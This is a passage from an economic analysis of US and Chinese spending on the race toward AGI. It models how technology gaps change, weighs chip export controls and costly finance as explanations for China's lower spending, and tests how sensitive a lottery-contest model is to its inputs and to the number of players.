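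Each gap is a logarithm, so 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much and zero means that the two are level. After any initial head start has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gaps change each year as follows:

- change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap
- change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap
- change in hardware gap = λh × hardware gap + μ × income gap

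The three λ terms describe how each gap grows or shrinks on its own. A negative λx means the follower is catching up through imitation and its own research, and a value of −0.14 halves the technology gap in about five years. β measures how much an economy learns from using AI widely, ρ how strongly better AI encourages wider use, and μ how much of any extra income goes into hardware.

A lead grows without limit if λx is positive, because better AI then directly produces still better AI. It can also grow when λx is negative. If hardware is plentiful, this happens when β × ρ exceeds λx × λz. Suppose the technology and deployment gaps start equal and each would shrink by 20 per cent a year on its own. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the gaps still shrink, by 10 per cent a year. If both are 0.3, the gaps grow by 10 per cent a year, although the follower is copying as fast as before. Sytsma calls this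 a development flywheel.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can use AI only as widely as its computers allow, which slows it down at first. But the leader is richer and can buy more computers, so it uses more AI and learns more. Its lead then grows if β × μ exceeds λx × (λh + μ). With λx and λh at −0.2 and μ at 0.05, β has to be above 0.6, which means the economy must learn a great deal from use.

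Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. The gaps closed in about 20 per cent of the runs. In about half, the leader was a hundred times richer than the follower within 20 years, and 96 per cent of those runs had a positive λx.

These shares are a poor guide to how likely such outcomes are, because about five runs in eight start with AI that improves itself. Sytsma draws λx evenly from −0.3 to 0.5. He gets the upper end by assuming that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the leader's gain survives copying. Of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative λx, only 82 (about one in 18) reached a hundredfold gap, and more than half ended with the gaps closing. The result therefore depends mainly on whether AI improves itself, and the two countries seem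 to differ on that question.

The length of the head start affects how far the economies diverge more than whether they diverge. When investment responds quickly, the share of runs that reach a hundredfold gap rises from 46 per cent with a three-month head start to 62 per cent with a two-year one. Sytsma also tested a late countermeasure that slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware once it is five times richer than the follower. At medium strength, this prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 per cent of the runs without self-improving AI, but in only 6 per cent of the runs with it. A country that plans to follow, and to act only if it falls badly behind, is therefore relying on AI not improving itself.

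The model can't replace a contest, because neither economy in it chooses its spending in order to win, but it can help estimate the follower's share. Suppose the follower's yearly gain from AGI starts at half the winner's, and both sides discount at 10 per cent. If the gap halves every five years, as Chinese planners may expect, the follower ends up with 77 per cent of the winner's total gain. If the gap grows by 10 per cent a year, the follower gets 24 per cent. If two countries agreed about AGI's size, date and probability but differed in this way about the gap, the one expecting it to grow would value the race 3.2 times as much as the other. That ratio is not far below the lowest estimate of the spending gap.

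The evidence so far better fits a shrinking or constant gap, since the followers' measured lag has not clearly widened since 2023. This is weak evidence about the future, because a lead might start to reinforce itself only when AI does most of the research. Goujon and colleagues think that self-improvement may need even more computing, which would favour the side with more chips. Sytsma's model treats copying as a fixed rate and does not model trade and distillation separately. He notes that if copying became easier as the gap widened, a lead that grows forever in his model would instead level off at a large but finite size.

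## Could chip shortages and costly finance explain the spending gap instead?

The explanations so far treat China's budget as a free choice. But a country that wants to win as much as its rival will still spend less if it can't get the chips or the money, just as Birch spent less than Alder when they agreed about the oil field but Birch owned too few rigs. Chinese companies may pay more for computing, face a limit on how much they can buy, or pay more to raise money. In the lottery contest, a higher price for computing can't explain the spending gap, but a limit on purchases or costly finance could explain all of it.

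The calculations below mostly start from the China Finance 40 Forum team's totals of $840 billion and $220 billion, which imply valuations of $5.1 trillion and $1.3 trillion if neither side is constrained. They again treat 2026 as the whole race, so the results are illustrative.

### Dearer computing

Suppose a Chinese dollar buys only a fraction h of the computing that an American dollar buys. Each side's chance of winning is now its share of the computing, so the American chance is

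x_US / (x_US + h × x_CN)

The lottery contest's two conditions for the best budgets then become:

- v_US × h × x_CN = (x_US + h × x_CN)²
- v_CN × h × x_US = (x_US + h × x_CN)²

The right-hand sides are the same, so h cancels and x_US / x_CN still equals v_US / v_CN, as it did when Birch's drilling cost half as much as Alder's. Expensive computing discourages Chinese spending because each dollar achieves less. It also makes China a weaker rival, so the United States cuts its spending by the same proportion. If h is one-half in the baseline, American spending falls from $953 billion to $585 billion and Chinese spending from $231 billion to $142 billion. The ratio stays at 4.1, but the American chance of winning rises from 80 to 89 per cent.

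Expensive chips therefore can't make one country spend 3.8 times as much as another that values the prize equally. But they do raise the valuations that spending implies. With h at one-half, spending of $840 billion and $220 billion implies valuations of $8.2 trillion and $2.1 trillion, so a modeller who ignores the price of computing will underestimate how much both sides value the prize.

This result requires a constant price. A Chinese company might buy its first chips cheaply and pay much more for later ones, from smugglers or from a domestic supplier with a long queue. The company decides whether to buy more based on the price of the last unit, but its total spending depends on the average price. The ratio of American to Chinese spending then equals the ratio of their valuations times the ratio of China's last-unit price to its average price. If the two countries valued the prize equally,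 China's last unit of computing would have to cost 3.8 times its average unit to produce the observed gap.

### A limit on purchases

Now suppose China can't buy more at any price, and that its $220 billion is the most it can spend. The United States still chooses freely, so its implied valuation is still $5.1 trillion. China's condition changes, because it would like to spend more and can't. Its last dollar therefore brings in at least a dollar, and possibly much more:

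v_CN ≥ (x_US + x_CN)² / x_US = $1.3 trillion

The $1.3 trillion is now only a lower bound. China could value the prize at $5.1 trillion, exactly as the United States does, or at $50 trillion, and the two budgets would look the same. (If American companies also can't get all the chips they want, the American $5.1 trillion is a lower bound too.)

If both sides value the prize at $5.1 trillion and the limit on Chinese spending disappears, each spends a quarter of that, or $1.28 trillion. Chinese spending rises almost sixfold, and American spending rises by 52 per cent. If the limit only doubles, to $440 billion, the United States spends $1.06 trillion. The limit is worth $1.9 trillion to the United States, because it raises the American chance of winning from 50 to 79 per cent and reduces what the country spends on the race.

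If China instead spends $220 billion because it values the prize at $1.3 trillion, offering it more chips at the same price changes nothing.

### Costly finance

Suppose China can buy all the chips it wants, but each dollar it spends costs it 1 + k dollars, because lenders charge more or investors demand a larger share of the company. (This k is unrelated to the one in Loury's research race.) China's expected gain is

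v_CN × x_CN / (x_US + x_CN) − (1 + k) × x_CN

Dividing the whole expression by 1 + k doesn't change which budget is best, and it gives the ordinary expression with a valuation of v_CN / (1 + k). So a country that values the prize at $5.1 trillion, but for which each dollar of spending costs $3.80, chooses the same budget as one that values the prize at $1.3 trillion and has no such extra cost.

For costly finance to explain the whole gap, each dollar would have to cost China $3.80. That would require China to pay about 13 percentage points a year more than the United States if it waits ten years for the prize, or about 27 points more if it waits five, which is a very high cost of finance. Costly finance more plausibly explains part of the gap. The midpoints of the two countries' belief ranges give a ratio of 2.1, and an extra 6 points a year for ten years would raise it to 3.8. The extra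 cost has the same effect as a higher Chinese discount rate, so a modeller should use one or the other, not both.

The table shows how a modeller could tell the three explanations apart.

| Why China spends $220bn | China's valuation | More chips at the same price | Finance as cheap as in America | China becomes more optimistic about AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differing beliefs | $1.3tn | No change | No change | Both sides spend more |
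| Limit on purchases, equal beliefs | $5.1tn | Both rise to $1.28tn | No change | No change |
| Costly finance, equal beliefs | $5.1tn | No change | Both rise to $1.28tn | Both sides spend more |

Both explanations can be partly true. If the United States values the prize at $5.1 trillion and China's valuation is lower by a factor of 2.1, the midpoint ratio, China would choose to spend about $540 billion. Beliefs would then explain why China wants to spend less than the United States, and a limit such as chip shortages or costly finance would explain why it spends only $220 billion.

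### The chip supply

American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, but until November 2026 Chinese companies could rent them in other countries. The US Commerce Department had advised that export rules did not cover renting out computing power because the owner ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October that rented overseas chips could supply about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

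In mid-November the department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule to stop companies from getting round the controls in this way (BIS, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-owned company more computing than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide (*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, The Vanguard USA, 2026), which is less than a hundredth of a 100,000-chip cluster. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and tightens the conditions for factories that make chips for Chinese designers.

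Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so the rule will have most of its effect in 2027. It may not last in its present form, because it is an interim rule open for comment until January. WilmerHale also notes that the bureau had earlier backed a bill to give it this power, apparently because it thought it needed legislation.

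Chinese factories can't easily make up the shortage. According to The Economist's article in Hindustan Times, only Huawei and the state-controlled chipmaker SMIC can supply comparably powerful chips, and American limits on chipmaking equipment hold back their output. SMIC can't solve this by spending more, because the limits also cover much of the less advanced equipment it would buy. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank that attributes much of China's lag to export controls, estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's.

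In the first quarter of 2026, Chinese demand for AI computing grew by 417 per cent and supply by 128 per cent, according to figures from a state-backed research academy in Caixin (2026). If supply had matched demand a year earlier, it would now meet only 44 per cent of demand. Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba paused or limited new subscriptions between April and July. Companies do this when they can't get more chips. A company held back only by doubts about AGI would have no reason to turn customers away.

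Low use of Chinese data centres is some evidence against a chip shortage. *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* (Wang) reports that many of those built since 2023 have stood idle or run at 20 to 30 per cent of capacity. But *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, treats the idea that China's data centres are empty as a lazy assumption, and notes that published estimates of the country's capacity differ by a factor of 15. Idle data centres are also compatible with a chip shortage if they lack good chips.

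China's chip shortage is partly its own choice. Regulators in Beijing have discouraged companies from buying the weaker Nvidia chips that Washington still allowed, and have at times blocked imports, to protect the country from sanctions and build up domestic suppliers. A government that expected AGI within five years would probably let its companies buy every chip they could find, while one that expected a long race might accept a few slow years in exchange for its own chip industry. The shortage limits what companies can spend, but it also partly reflects the government's beliefs about timing, so treating it purely as a constraint would overstate how much China values the prize.

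### The money

Logan Wright of Rhodium Group told The New York Times that financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" than chips in the long run, according to Stan. Wright's case rests mainly on cash. Rhodium Group's *Examining China’s AI Financing* finds that the combined free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. The half-year figure would have been positive without Tencent's AI-related prepayments of about 51 billion yuan in the second quarter.

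American companies have the same problem, but they can borrow easily. The free cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026. They raised $163 billion of net debt in those six months, mostly through long-term bonds. Chinese companies rely on bank loans and on selling shares. Selling shares is expensive for Chinese cloud companies because they trade at lower valuations than American ones, according to Caixin Global's digest of a Moody's report. The Economist found that Chinese investors were also more likely to push down a company's share price for spending heavily on AI, at a time when American investors still rewarded it.

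Cheap bank loans in China don't reach every company. Banks increasingly lend at around 3 per cent or less, largely because a growing share of their lending goes to state-owned companies, which can press for low rates, and a shrinking share to private ones, according to Rhodium Group's *China's Financial and Fiscal Decay* (2026). A state telecoms operator may therefore borrow more cheaply than an American company, while a private laboratory may find no bank willing to lend. The lack of finance then limits how much the laboratory can buy, rather than raising its cost per dollar. State banks have begun offering AI companies "token loans" based on how much computing they use, but these are typically only several million yuan per borrower (Caixin's *Chinese Banks Launch 'Token Loans' to Fund AI Firms* (2026)). By comparison, Alibaba spent more than 20 million yuan an hour on capex in the third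 quarter.

Venture capital comes with harsher terms in China than in America. According to Wang, more than 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals require the company to buy back the investor's stake, with interest, if it misses a target, such as listing its shares by a certain date. In about two-thirds of those deals, the founder is personally liable. Government funds nominally invest for 15 to 20 years, but the local officials and private managers who handle the money want results in three to five. A founder who expects AGI in 2036 will struggle to raise money from investors who need to be repaid by 2031.

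Yet Wang concludes that the supply of funding "is not the binding constraint" on Chinese AI companies, and The Economist says that they have lacked things to buy rather than capital. Wang is writing mainly about start-ups, and Rhodium about much larger sums for data centres, so the two disagree less than they seem to. Wright is also writing about the long run. Chips may limit Chinese spending first, and finance may become the limit if the chip supply improves. In *The AI Race Beyond Chips*, Yu (2026) similarly argues that access to chips only allows a company to build, and that financing determines whether it does.

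Liang of DeepSeek has blamed all three obstacles. He told investors that "we simply can't afford to train the largest models", as Stan reports. Reuters and TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026) report that at the same leaked meeting he named computing power as the biggest constraint, hoped to buy chips at a reasonable price, and said the gap with America was one of resources, not talent. He was asking for money at the time, so he had a reason to blame resources. DeepSeek had also turned down outside money for years, so its limit was partly its own choice.

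The cost of finance also depends partly on beliefs. China's AI models together bring in about $10.7 billion a year, less than 8 per cent of this year's capex, and investors who doubt that AGI will change this will demand better terms. In that case, founders face costly finance because investors hold differing beliefs about AI. The buyback clauses are a better example of a constraint separate from those beliefs, because Chinese investors use them in every industry.

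### What happened when the constraints changed?

The best comparison within China is between Alibaba and Tencent in 2025. Rhodium says Tencent's capex drifted lower because it had trouble getting chips, while Alibaba could make its own and had better access to overseas data centres. Alibaba's investment rose from 86 billion yuan to 126 billion in the financial year to March 2026, according to BOFIT. The two companies share a government and a capital market, so the difference suggests that chips were holding Tencent back. But Alibaba's chief executive also began calling AGI a certainty in 2025, so the companies' beliefs may have differed too.

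In 2026 SMIC's output rose, and Washington let Nvidia sell China its H200, a good but not leading chip. Tencent spent 84.7 billion yuan in the first half of the year, more than in the whole of 2025, and another 81.4 billion in the third quarter (The Straits Times, *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*). The third-quarter figure was 527 per cent higher than a year earlier (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). It is much more likely that Tencent had been waiting for chips than that its opinion of AGI changed that much in a year.

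The doubling of China's total spending in 2026 still doesn't settle the question, because explanations based on beliefs, chips, finance and ordinary demand all predict higher spending that year. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to 世界新聞網. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Draws More Funding in Six Months Than All of 2025* quotes an investor who says that companies now set their own price and give him days to accept it. The Five-Year Plan also mentioned AGI in March, customers wanted far more computing, and memory chips became more expensive.

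A limit on China's spending removes one earlier puzzle, the near-doubling of China's valuation that Capital Group's figures implied between 2025 and 2026. If a limit held China back in both years, its valuation need not have changed. But a limit explains less of the rise in American spending. With the American valuation fixed at its 2025 level of $4.1 trillion, loosening China's limit from $57 billion to $118 billion would raise American spending from $425 billion to $576 billion. Actual spending rose to $791 billion, so most of the increase must have another cause.

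Official language and share prices are weaker tests. Chinese spending jumped in the quarter after the Five-Year Plan appeared, but companies usually order chips and buildings well before they pay for them, so the plan probably did not cause the jump. Stan reports that China's STAR 50 index of technology shares has fallen 43 per cent since late July. Yet Alibaba and Tencent together spent about 9 per cent more in the third quarter than in the second. That is evidence against finance being the immediate limit on the largest companies' spending, though Alibaba's own spending fell by a quarter and it was planning to sell HK$80 billion of new shares.

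The November rule is the clearest change in a single constraint, and companies responded to it within weeks. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that three sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and that one expects Tencent to spend less in 2027 than in 2026. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might lower its target of 20 gigawatts of data centres. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, has suspended some orders from Chinese designers. The sources say domestic factories can't make enough chips to replace the rented ones, which suggests that limited supply, rather than weak demand, is holding back spending.

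These are still plans, and the companies disagree about how much the rule hurts them. Tencent says it will barely affect its cloud business, which mostly runs finished models and needs a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips to do so. Tencent's next model will take longer to train, though. Moonshot warned that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. The rule therefore affects training most, and training is the part of AI spending most directly connected to a race. Alibaba, by contrast, says its own chips can already train very large models.

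Tightening a limit is also a poor test of what China wanted before. Even a sceptical country will spend less than it would like if it loses enough chips, so a fall in 2027 would show that chips had become the limit, but not that they already were in 2026. Loosening a limit is a better test, because a sceptical country would not buy the extra chips. Sales of the H200 could have provided that test, but Nvidia has stopped shipping it to China, according to CNA. Liang thinks Huawei could make Nvidia dispensable within a year. If he is right, and finance and official policy stay roughly as they are, spending after that will be better evidence of Chinese beliefs than anything in the 2026 figures.

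American budgets will also test the lottery contest itself. If the limit on China falls by a third, to $147 billion, the contest predicts that the United States will respond by cutting its spending from $840 billion to $719 billion. Moody's expects the biggest American companies to spend close to $1 trillion in 2027. If they do while Chinese spending falls, either the American valuation has risen sharply or these companies are not basing their budgets on what China spends.

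## How far do the predictions move when the parameters change?

So far the lottery contest has mostly used one set of values, an American valuation of $6.07 trillion and a Chinese one of $1.47 trillion, but the evidence would support many others. Changing its inputs while keeping the contest fixed shows which predictions depend on those particular values. All the results are illustrative, because the belief ranges are judgements.

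### Percentage responses

In equilibrium, American spending is v_US² × v_CN / (v_US + v_CN)². If the American valuation rises by 1 per cent, the numerator rises by about 2 per cent. The denominator rises by about 1.61 per cent, because v_US makes up 80.5 per cent of the sum being squared. American spending therefore rises by about 0.39 per cent. The formula for Chinese spending has the same denominator, but its numerator contains v_US only once and so rises by 1 per cent. Chinese spending therefore falls by about 0.61 per cent.

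China's valuation is the other 19.5 per cent of the sum. If that valuation rises by 1 per cent, Chinese spending rises by 2 − 0.39 = 1.61 per cent and American spending by 1 − 0.39 = 0.61 per cent.

Economists call these responses elasticities. In this contest they depend only on the ratio of the two valuations.

| American valuation divided by Chinese | American spending, if America's valuation rises 1% | American spending, if China's rises 1% | Chinese spending, if China's rises 1% | Chinese spending, if America's rises 1% |
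|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00% | 0 | +1.00% | 0 |
| 2.1 (midpoints of the belief ranges) | +0.65% | +0.35% | +1.35% | −0.35% |
| 4.1 (baseline) | +0.39% | +0.61% | +1.61% | −0.61% |
| 10 | +0.18% | +0.82% | +1.82% | −0.82% |

If the two sides valued the prize equally, a slight change in one side's valuation would not change the other's budget. As the gap between their valuations widens, the American budget depends less on how much Americans value AGI and more on how much the Chinese do. In the baseline, a 1 per cent rise in China's valuation adds $3.7 billion to Chinese spending and $5.8 billion to American spending.

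The same calculation applies to the beliefs behind a valuation. If China expects AGI in eleven years instead of ten, its valuation falls by 9.5 per cent. Chinese spending then falls by 15 per cent, to $197 billion, and American spending by 6 per cent, to $895 billion.

In every row of the table, each side's two responses add up to 1. So if both sides decide the prize is worth 1 per cent more, both budgets rise by 1 per cent and their ratio doesn't change.

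The response to a 1 per cent change in a parameter is a poor guide to the effect of a large change, because that response changes as the parameter does. For the doubled valuations discussed earlier, the table below compares the contest model's exact prediction with the result of multiplying the 1 per cent response by a hundred.

| Change from the baseline | American spending, shortcut | American spending, exact | Chinese spending, shortcut | Chinese spending, exact |
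|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's valuation doubles | $1,534bn | $1,334bn | $603bn | $647bn |
| America's valuation doubles | $1,325bn | $1,170bn | $90bn | $142bn |

When America's valuation doubles, the shortcut overstates the rise in American spending by about 70 per cent. It also predicts that China will cut its budget by 61 per cent, compared with 39 per cent in the contest.

### One input at a time

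The usual way to test a calibration is to move one input across its plausible range while holding the others fixed. The table shows how the predicted ratio of American to Chinese spending changes when this is done from two starting points: the baseline, where the ratio is 4.1, and the midpoints of the belief ranges, where it is 2.1.

| Input | Range | Ratio, starting from the baseline | Ratio, starting from the midpoints |
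|---|---|---|---|
| American probability of AGI | 0.5–0.9 | 4.1–7.4 | 1.5–2.7 |
| Chinese probability of AGI | 0.3–0.7 | 2.7–1.2 | 3.5–1.5 |
| American date | 2028–2038 | 5.6–2.0 | 3.4–1.3 |
| Chinese date | 2032–2042 | 2.8–7.5 | 1.3–3.4 |
| Discount rate, both sides | 5–15% | 3.2–5.3 | 1.7–2.6 |
| Discount rate, China only | 5–15% | 2.5–6.8 | 1.2–3.6 |
| Prize, both sides | $5tn–$100tn | 4.1 | 2.1 |
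| Prize, China only | $20tn–$4tn | 4.1–20.6 | 2.1–10.4 |

Of the beliefs about AGI itself, the dates affect the ratio most. Moving either side's date across its ten-year range changes the ratio by a factor of 2.7, compared with 2.3 for the Chinese probability and 1.8 for the American one. A shared discount rate has a smaller effect than any of these.

A separate Chinese discount rate matters at least as much as the dates, and there is some reason to expect the two countries' rates to differ. According to a July commentary summarised by Caixin Global (2026), the American equity risk premium, the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds, has dropped to zero, while the Chinese premium is still noticeable. Wachter and Wachter assumed a premium of about five points for the United States. If the American discount rate were 5 per cent and the Chinese rate 15, the ratio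 at the midpoints would rise from 2.1 to 5.1 with no change in beliefs about AI. That is a larger increase than any change of date or probability in the table produces from the same starting point.

The last row changes the ratio most and has the least evidence behind it. It uses a Chinese prize of $4 trillion, which is what remains of $20 trillion if China expects to recover 80 per cent of the gain by following, and the 80 per cent was invented. The Caixin commentary says China's prize might also be smaller because cheaper labour makes it less urgent to replace workers with machines, but it doesn't estimate the size of this effect.

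The size of the shared prize has no effect on the ratio of the two budgets but a very large effect on their amounts. With the other parameters at baseline, a $5 trillion prize gives budgets of $238 billion and $58 billion for the whole race, and a $100 trillion prize gives $4.8 trillion and $1.2 trillion. The prize is therefore the most important input for predicting dollar amounts.

### Which spending figure to match

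When we infer valuations from spending, the uncertainty comes from the spending figures. Depending on which published estimates for 2026 we use, the American valuation is anywhere from 3.8 to more than 10 times the Chinese one.

The ratio of American to Chinese investment may be even lower than 3.8. Goldman Sachs now estimates AI-related investment inside the United States at $581 billion this year. That is well below the $794 billion usually given for the large cloud companies, because some of their capex is unrelated to AI and some is spent abroad. Dividing $581 billion by the $160 billion of Chinese capex that The Korea Times reports gives a ratio of 3.6. But the domestic figure probably understates American effort in a race, because an American company can train a frontier model as well in a Malaysian data centre as in a Texan one.

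To make each ratio easier to judge, the table shows how doubtful China would have to be about AGI, or how late it would have to expect it, to produce that ratio. Each column changes only one belief and keeps everything else at its midpoint.

| Spending estimates | Ratio | Chinese probability needed | Or Chinese date needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, inside the US, against Chinese capex | 3.6 | 0.29 | 2043 |
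| China Finance 40 Forum team, all AI spending | 3.8 | 0.27 | 2043 |
| Rhodium Group, AI infrastructure | 5.8 | 0.18 | 2047 |
| Capital Group, major technology firms | 6.7 | 0.16 | 2049 |
| Goldman's forecast for the largest firms | 7.5 | 0.14 | 2050 |
| The Economist, at its limits | 10 | 0.10 | 2053 |

Every entry lies outside the combined Chinese ranges of 0.3 to 0.7 and 2032 to 2042, though the first two rows are only just outside. The choice of spending measure changes the implied Chinese probability by a factor of 2.8, about as much as moving a date across its whole range changes the ratio. So uncertainty about how much China spends undermines the calibration as much as uncertainty about what it believes.

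Calibrating the model to venture capital figures would give absurd results. According to The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power* (2026), CICC, a state-backed Chinese investment firm, found that American venture investment in AI was nearly 30 times China's in 2025. If we treated these figures as race spending, the Chinese probability of AGI would be below 4 per cent.

### Moving several inputs together

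Starting from the midpoints, no single change to a date, a probability or a discount rate raises the ratio to 3.8. But if China's probability is 0.3 and its date is 2042, both at the edge of their ranges, the ratio is 5.7, which almost exactly matches Rhodium's figures. Changing one parameter at a time would therefore miss that differing beliefs about AGI could explain the spending gap.

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) describes the general mistake of changing only one input at a time. If every combination of three inputs is a point in a cube, with the modeller's preferred values at the centre, this method reaches the middle of each face but never a corner. All the points it tries lie within the largest ball that fits inside the cube, and that ball fills about half of it. The share falls to about 16 per cent with the five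 inputs that matter here (two probabilities, two dates and a shared discount rate), and to a quarter of one per cent with ten.

Testing a model one input at a time is still common. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that about a third did this, while 41 per cent used a global method, which varies the inputs together. In economics and finance, one-at-a-time tests outnumbered global ones by eight to five. Saltelli and colleagues accept one-at-a-time testing only for linear models, in which the effect of each input doesn't depend on the values of the others.

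They also distinguish uncertainty analysis, which measures how widely the prediction could vary, from sensitivity analysis, which identifies the inputs that cause the variation. Economists often treat the two as one, but uncertainty analysis should come first.

The predicted spending ratio is about 2.1 in the middle case. It reaches 3.8 in about 14 per cent of parameter combinations and 5.8 in about 4 per cent, and it falls below 1 in about 7 per cent. These figures hold if every value in each belief range is equally likely, the shared discount rate is equally likely to be anything from 5 to 15 per cent, the inputs are independent, and both sides see the same prize.

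These shares describe the assumed ranges and are weak evidence of how likely each outcome is in the world, but a modeller can use them to see which predictions are fragile. The United States outspends China in about 93 per cent of the combinations, and in all of those a rise in American optimism reduces Chinese spending. A 1 per cent rise in the American valuation cuts Chinese spending by 0.92 per cent at the most extreme combination, but has almost no effect where the valuations are nearly equal.

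*Uncertainty quantification and global sensitivity analysis for economic models* (Harenberg, Marelli and colleagues, 2019) recommends Sobol' indices for measuring how much each input contributes to the variance in a model's output. A first-order index is the share of that variance that would disappear, on average, if the modeller learned the true value of one input. A total index adds the share that the input causes in combination with others.

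This model is simple enough to work out these numbers by hand, whereas large models need thousands of runs to estimate them. The logarithm of the spending ratio equals the logarithm of the American probability, minus the logarithm of the Chinese one, plus the discount rate times the gap between the dates, so the only interaction is between the discount rate and that gap.

| Input | First-order index | Total index |
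|---|---|---|
| American date | 30% | 32% |
| Chinese date | 30% | 32% |
| Chinese probability | 21% | 21% |
| American probability | 10% | 10% |
| Shared discount rate | 5% | 10% |

The ranking agrees with the one-at-a-time table. The discount rate's effect doubles when interactions are included, because a high rate matters only if the dates are far apart.

The ranking is also less certain than the percentages suggest. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018) points out that the user has to choose a probability distribution for every input, and nobody has published one for Chinese beliefs about AGI. If dates near the middle of each range are likelier than dates at the ends (a triangular distribution), each date's first-order index drops to 22 per cent and the Chinese probability ranks first with an index of 30 per cent. If the two countries have separate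 discount rates, each between 5 and 15 per cent, the Chinese rate ranks first with an index of 25 per cent.

The inputs probably aren't independent either. People who doubt that AGI will ever come tend to expect it late if it does, which would make ratios above 3.8 more common than one in seven. But Americans and Chinese read the same news, so their expected dates may move together, which would make the ratio vary less. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review article, warns that the most widely used estimators of Sobol' indices can't handle dependent inputs, though several researchers have developed methods that can.

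Saltelli and colleagues, following the econometrician Edward Leamer, write that varying all the inputs honestly may give an inconveniently wide range of answers, which tempts modellers to narrow the input ranges until the result looks better. The baseline is open to a similar complaint, since its low Chinese probability brings the ratio conveniently close to the lowest estimate of actual spending. Only about one combination in nine from the full ranges gives a ratio as high as 4.1.

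## Which predictions depend on how the race is modelled?

The ranges above come from varying the inputs to a race between two players, one American and one Chinese. Most American AI spending comes from companies that compete with one another, and if each company counts as a player, the gap between American and Chinese valuations almost disappears. Other predictions change if winning endangers everyone, or if one side misjudges the other. The worked figures are again illustrations. Unless they use the baseline, they treat the China Finance 40 Forum team's totals for 2026, $840 billion for the US and $220 billion for China, as all the spending in the race.

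### Four American firms

Stein (2002), in *Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More than Two Contestants*, solved the lottery contest for any number of players with different valuations. As before, each player keeps spending until its last dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings. If total spending is X and one player spends x, another dollar raises that player's chance of winning by (X − x) / X². Its valuation v must therefore satisfy v × (X − x) = X², which gives

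v = X / (1 − share), where the share is x / X

Suppose four equal American firms spend $210 billion each and China, as one player, spends $220 billion. Each American firm then has 19.8 per cent of the $1,060 billion total and China has 20.8 per cent, so the formula gives valuations of $1.32 trillion for each American firm and $1.34 trillion for China. With the same total spending but only two players, the American valuation was 3.8 times the Chinese one.

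The gap disappears because a firm that spends $210 billion against $850 billion from everyone else is in almost the same position as China, which spends $220 billion against $840 billion. Four firms that outbid one another can together spend four times as much as China without valuing the prize as highly as a single America would have to if China were its only rival.

The table shows the result for different numbers of players. Valuations are per player, and the last two columns assume that all players on one side change their valuations together.

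| Players | Implied American valuation | Implied Chinese valuation | Ratio | American spending, if Chinese valuations rise 1% | Chinese spending, if American valuations rise 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One America, one China | $5.1tn | $1.3tn | 3.8 | +0.6% | −0.6% |
| Two American firms, one China | $1.8tn | $1.3tn | 1.3 | −0.2% | −1.7% |
| Four American firms, one China | $1.3tn | $1.3tn | 1.0 | −0.6% | −2.3% |
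| Four American firms, four Chinese | $1.3tn | $1.1tn | 1.2 | −1.7% | −7.9% |

Splitting America into just two firms removes most of the gap. It also reverses the American response to Chinese beliefs, because a player spends more when a rival's valuation rises if it accounts for over half of all spending, and less if it accounts for under half. America as a whole has 79 per cent of the spending, but no single American firm has half. If China's valuation doubled, a single America would raise its spending from $840 billion to $1.15 trillion, whereas four American firms would cut their combined spending to $517 billion. In the four-firm case, Dean Ball's worry about an "AGI-pilled" China would be misplaced, at least as a worry about cost.

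The discouragement effect, by contrast, gets stronger and can now push China out of the race. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* gives the rule that a player stays out when total spending reaches its valuation. If four American firms each held the baseline valuation of $6.07 trillion, they would together spend $4.55 trillion. That exceeds China's valuation of $1.47 trillion, so China would spend nothing.

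Since China does spend, its valuation must be more than three-quarters of each American firm's if the four American firms are equal. Each American firm's valuation is therefore less than a third higher than China's, whichever spending estimate is used. Even The Economist's spending ratio of 10 implies a valuation ratio of only 1.2. The choice of spending measure hardly matters here, although it mattered a lot with two players.

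More players also mean more spending for the same prize. If the four firms merged and the new company valued the prize at the same $1.32 trillion, American spending would fall from $840 billion to $330 billion, and Chinese spending would rise to $334 billion. *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations* (2006) proves that adding a player increases the share of the prize that players spend in total, although any one player's budget may rise or fall. High American spending could therefore come from having many competitors, even if none of them is unusually optimistic about AGI.

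### Whom are American companies racing?

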